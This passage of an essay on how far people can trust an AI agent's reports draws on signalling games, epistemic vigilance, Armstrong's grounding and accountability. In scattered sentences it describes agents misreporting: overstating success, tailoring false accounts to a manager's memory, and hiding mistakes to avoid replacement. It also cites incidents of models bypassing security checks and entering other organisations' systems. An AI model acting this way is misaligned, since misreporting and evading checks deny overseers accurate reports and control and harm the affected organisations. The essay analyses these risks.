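If the manager believed exact figures, a colleague who needed four days would say "five". A manager who expected this would subtract a day, so the colleague would say "six", and so on. Exact figures therefore can't be credible. The most informative arrangement that works has only two messages:

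- "It's a short job" means less than three days, and the manager allows the average, 1.5 days.
- "It's a long job" means more than three days, and the manager allows 6.5.

A colleague who needs exactly three days wants four. Both allowances are 2.5 days away from that, so either message suits the colleague equally well. Colleagues who need less time do better by saying "short" and those who need more do better by saying "long", so neither group has a reason to lie. If the colleague wanted only half a day extra, they could use three messages. If they wanted at least 2.5 extra days, the manager could learn nothing from what they said.

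The result assumes that no report carries a penalty in itself, that the manager can't check, and that the two will not deal with each other again. In an office, the manager may find out how long the job took and remember it next time, which makes more precise reports credible. Even so, the result creates a difficulty for LaCroix, who treats unequal information as the main problem and language as part of the solution. How much information language can transfer depends on how far the parties' interests already agree. An AI agent whose training rewarded approval might similarly overstate how well a job had gone.

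In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber and colleagues explain how people can learn so much from one another. They compare conversation to walking down a busy street, where pedestrians can trust one another not to collide only because everyone keeps half an eye on the others. Listeners likewise pay some attention to who is speaking and whether the message fits what they already believe. If it doesn't fit, they have to doubt the speaker or change their minds. For example, when an agent reports that there were no drafts from before June, a manager who remembers writing one in May has a reason to check. This protection is weaker against an agent that knows what the manager remembers and adjusts its report to match, so understanding the manager better would make such a report harder to catch.

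### Counting the people in a room

Armstrong builds some of this caution into his account of grounding. He asks when one agent, B, should regard another agent's symbols as grounded. Take the number of people in a room. A's symbol for this number is perfectly grounded for B if, whatever B has observed and for every number *n*,

P(A thinks there are *n* people) = P(there are *n* people),

where both probabilities are B's own. Suppose B is outside and thinks there is a 70% chance that the room holds six people and a 30% chance that it holds seven. If A is inside counting, B should also think there is about a 70% chance that A's count is six. B will then accept whatever number A reports.

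If A and B change places, B can see six people and is certain of the number, but has no idea what A, now in the corridor, believes. A's symbol no longer tracks B's, although A means the same by "six" as before. Perfect grounding would require B to trust A's estimate over B's own in every situation, so Armstrong considers it far too strict in practice. Even inside the room, A might count a lifelike robot as a person in poor light. The useful questions are what A's symbols track and in which circumstances, and B has to answer them by judging A's knowledge, honesty and accuracy. For example, a manager may learn that the agent's use of "superseded" is reliable for reports but not for contracts.

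This idea concerns what a symbol is worth to a listener, whereas Harnad's concerns whether the symbol means anything to the system that uses it. It also combines three problems with an agent's report that the manager may need to distinguish, because each needs a different response. The manager may have misunderstood the report, the agent may have been misinformed, or the agent may have been dishonest.

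A simple calculation shows how these faults add up. Suppose the manager understands the agent's report as intended with probability 0.95, the agent is well informed with probability 0.9, and it is honest with probability 0.9. If these are independent, the probability that the report is sound in all three respects is

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.77.

So the manager should rely on the report less than any one of the three figures alone would justify. The chance that the report is true may be somewhat higher than 0.77, because it could be true by luck, for instance if a misinformed agent guessed right.

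Perfect understanding would raise the result only to 0.81, while either perfect honesty or perfect information would raise it to about 0.86. With these figures, the manager would gain more from checking a sample of files than from discussing what "old" means. If the manager understood the agent's reports only half of the time, the discussion would help more.

The three problems are probably not independent. An agent that has lost part of its instructions may misdescribe the job and also be wrong about whether it finished. The share of unspoiled reports therefore lies between 75%, if the problems never occur together (5% + 10% + 10% spoiled), and 90%, if they overlap as much as possible (10% spoiled).

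The calculation applies to an agent's reports, not its conduct. The OpenAI model that bypassed the security check gave the user an honest and apparently accurate account of what it was doing.

### Promises and something to lose

A column in Communications of the ACM argues that trust also grows out of a record of kept commitments, and that language models cannot make commitments. When the colleague says "I'll have it done by Friday", he takes on an obligation, and the manager may be angry if he breaks it. A model can produce the same sentence and record what was agreed. But according to the column, predicting the words of a promise is very different from making one, and a model has no concerns of its own and no relationship that a broken promise could damage.

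It may not matter to the manager whether the agent has really promised anything, as long as it does the job. But a person's promise is also evidence of what they will do, because they may feel guilty or lose friends or their job if they break it. Other people also help to enforce promises. In experiments that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002, participants gave up their own money to punish others who had not contributed to a group project, even though they gained nothing by it. Cooperation flourished with this punishment and broke down without it. Gossip has a similar effect, and LaCroix cites it as one reason human cooperation depends on language.

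An AI agent doesn't obviously have anything to lose in this sense. Developers could try to give it something to lose, such as a strong preference for staying in operation, but this might make matters worse, because an agent that wants to avoid being replaced has a reason to hide its mistakes.

The main reply is that institutions can supply the accountability. People drive over a bridge, though it can't feel guilt, because engineers, inspectors and courts have something to lose if it falls. The column in Communications of the ACM similarly observes that when a language model causes damage, people hold its designers responsible. After its incidents, Anthropic wrote that it would approach the fixes as though it alone were responsible, although its partner had also been involved. Anthropic also bore consequences, which OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety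 Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public register of incidents, lists as a temporary halt in AI training, stronger security and organisational changes.

This gives developers a reason to make agents reliable, but it is only an indirect substitute for an agent that cares about keeping its word. The developer is also an agent of the people who use its product, and its interests may differ from theirs, which is a version of Bostrom's problem between sponsor and developer. A manager's lost drafts may also be too small a loss for any regulator or court to take up.

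Accountability also depends on somebody noticing what happened. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when it searched its records after OpenAI disclosed a similar case. It reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed that anyone had been in its systems.
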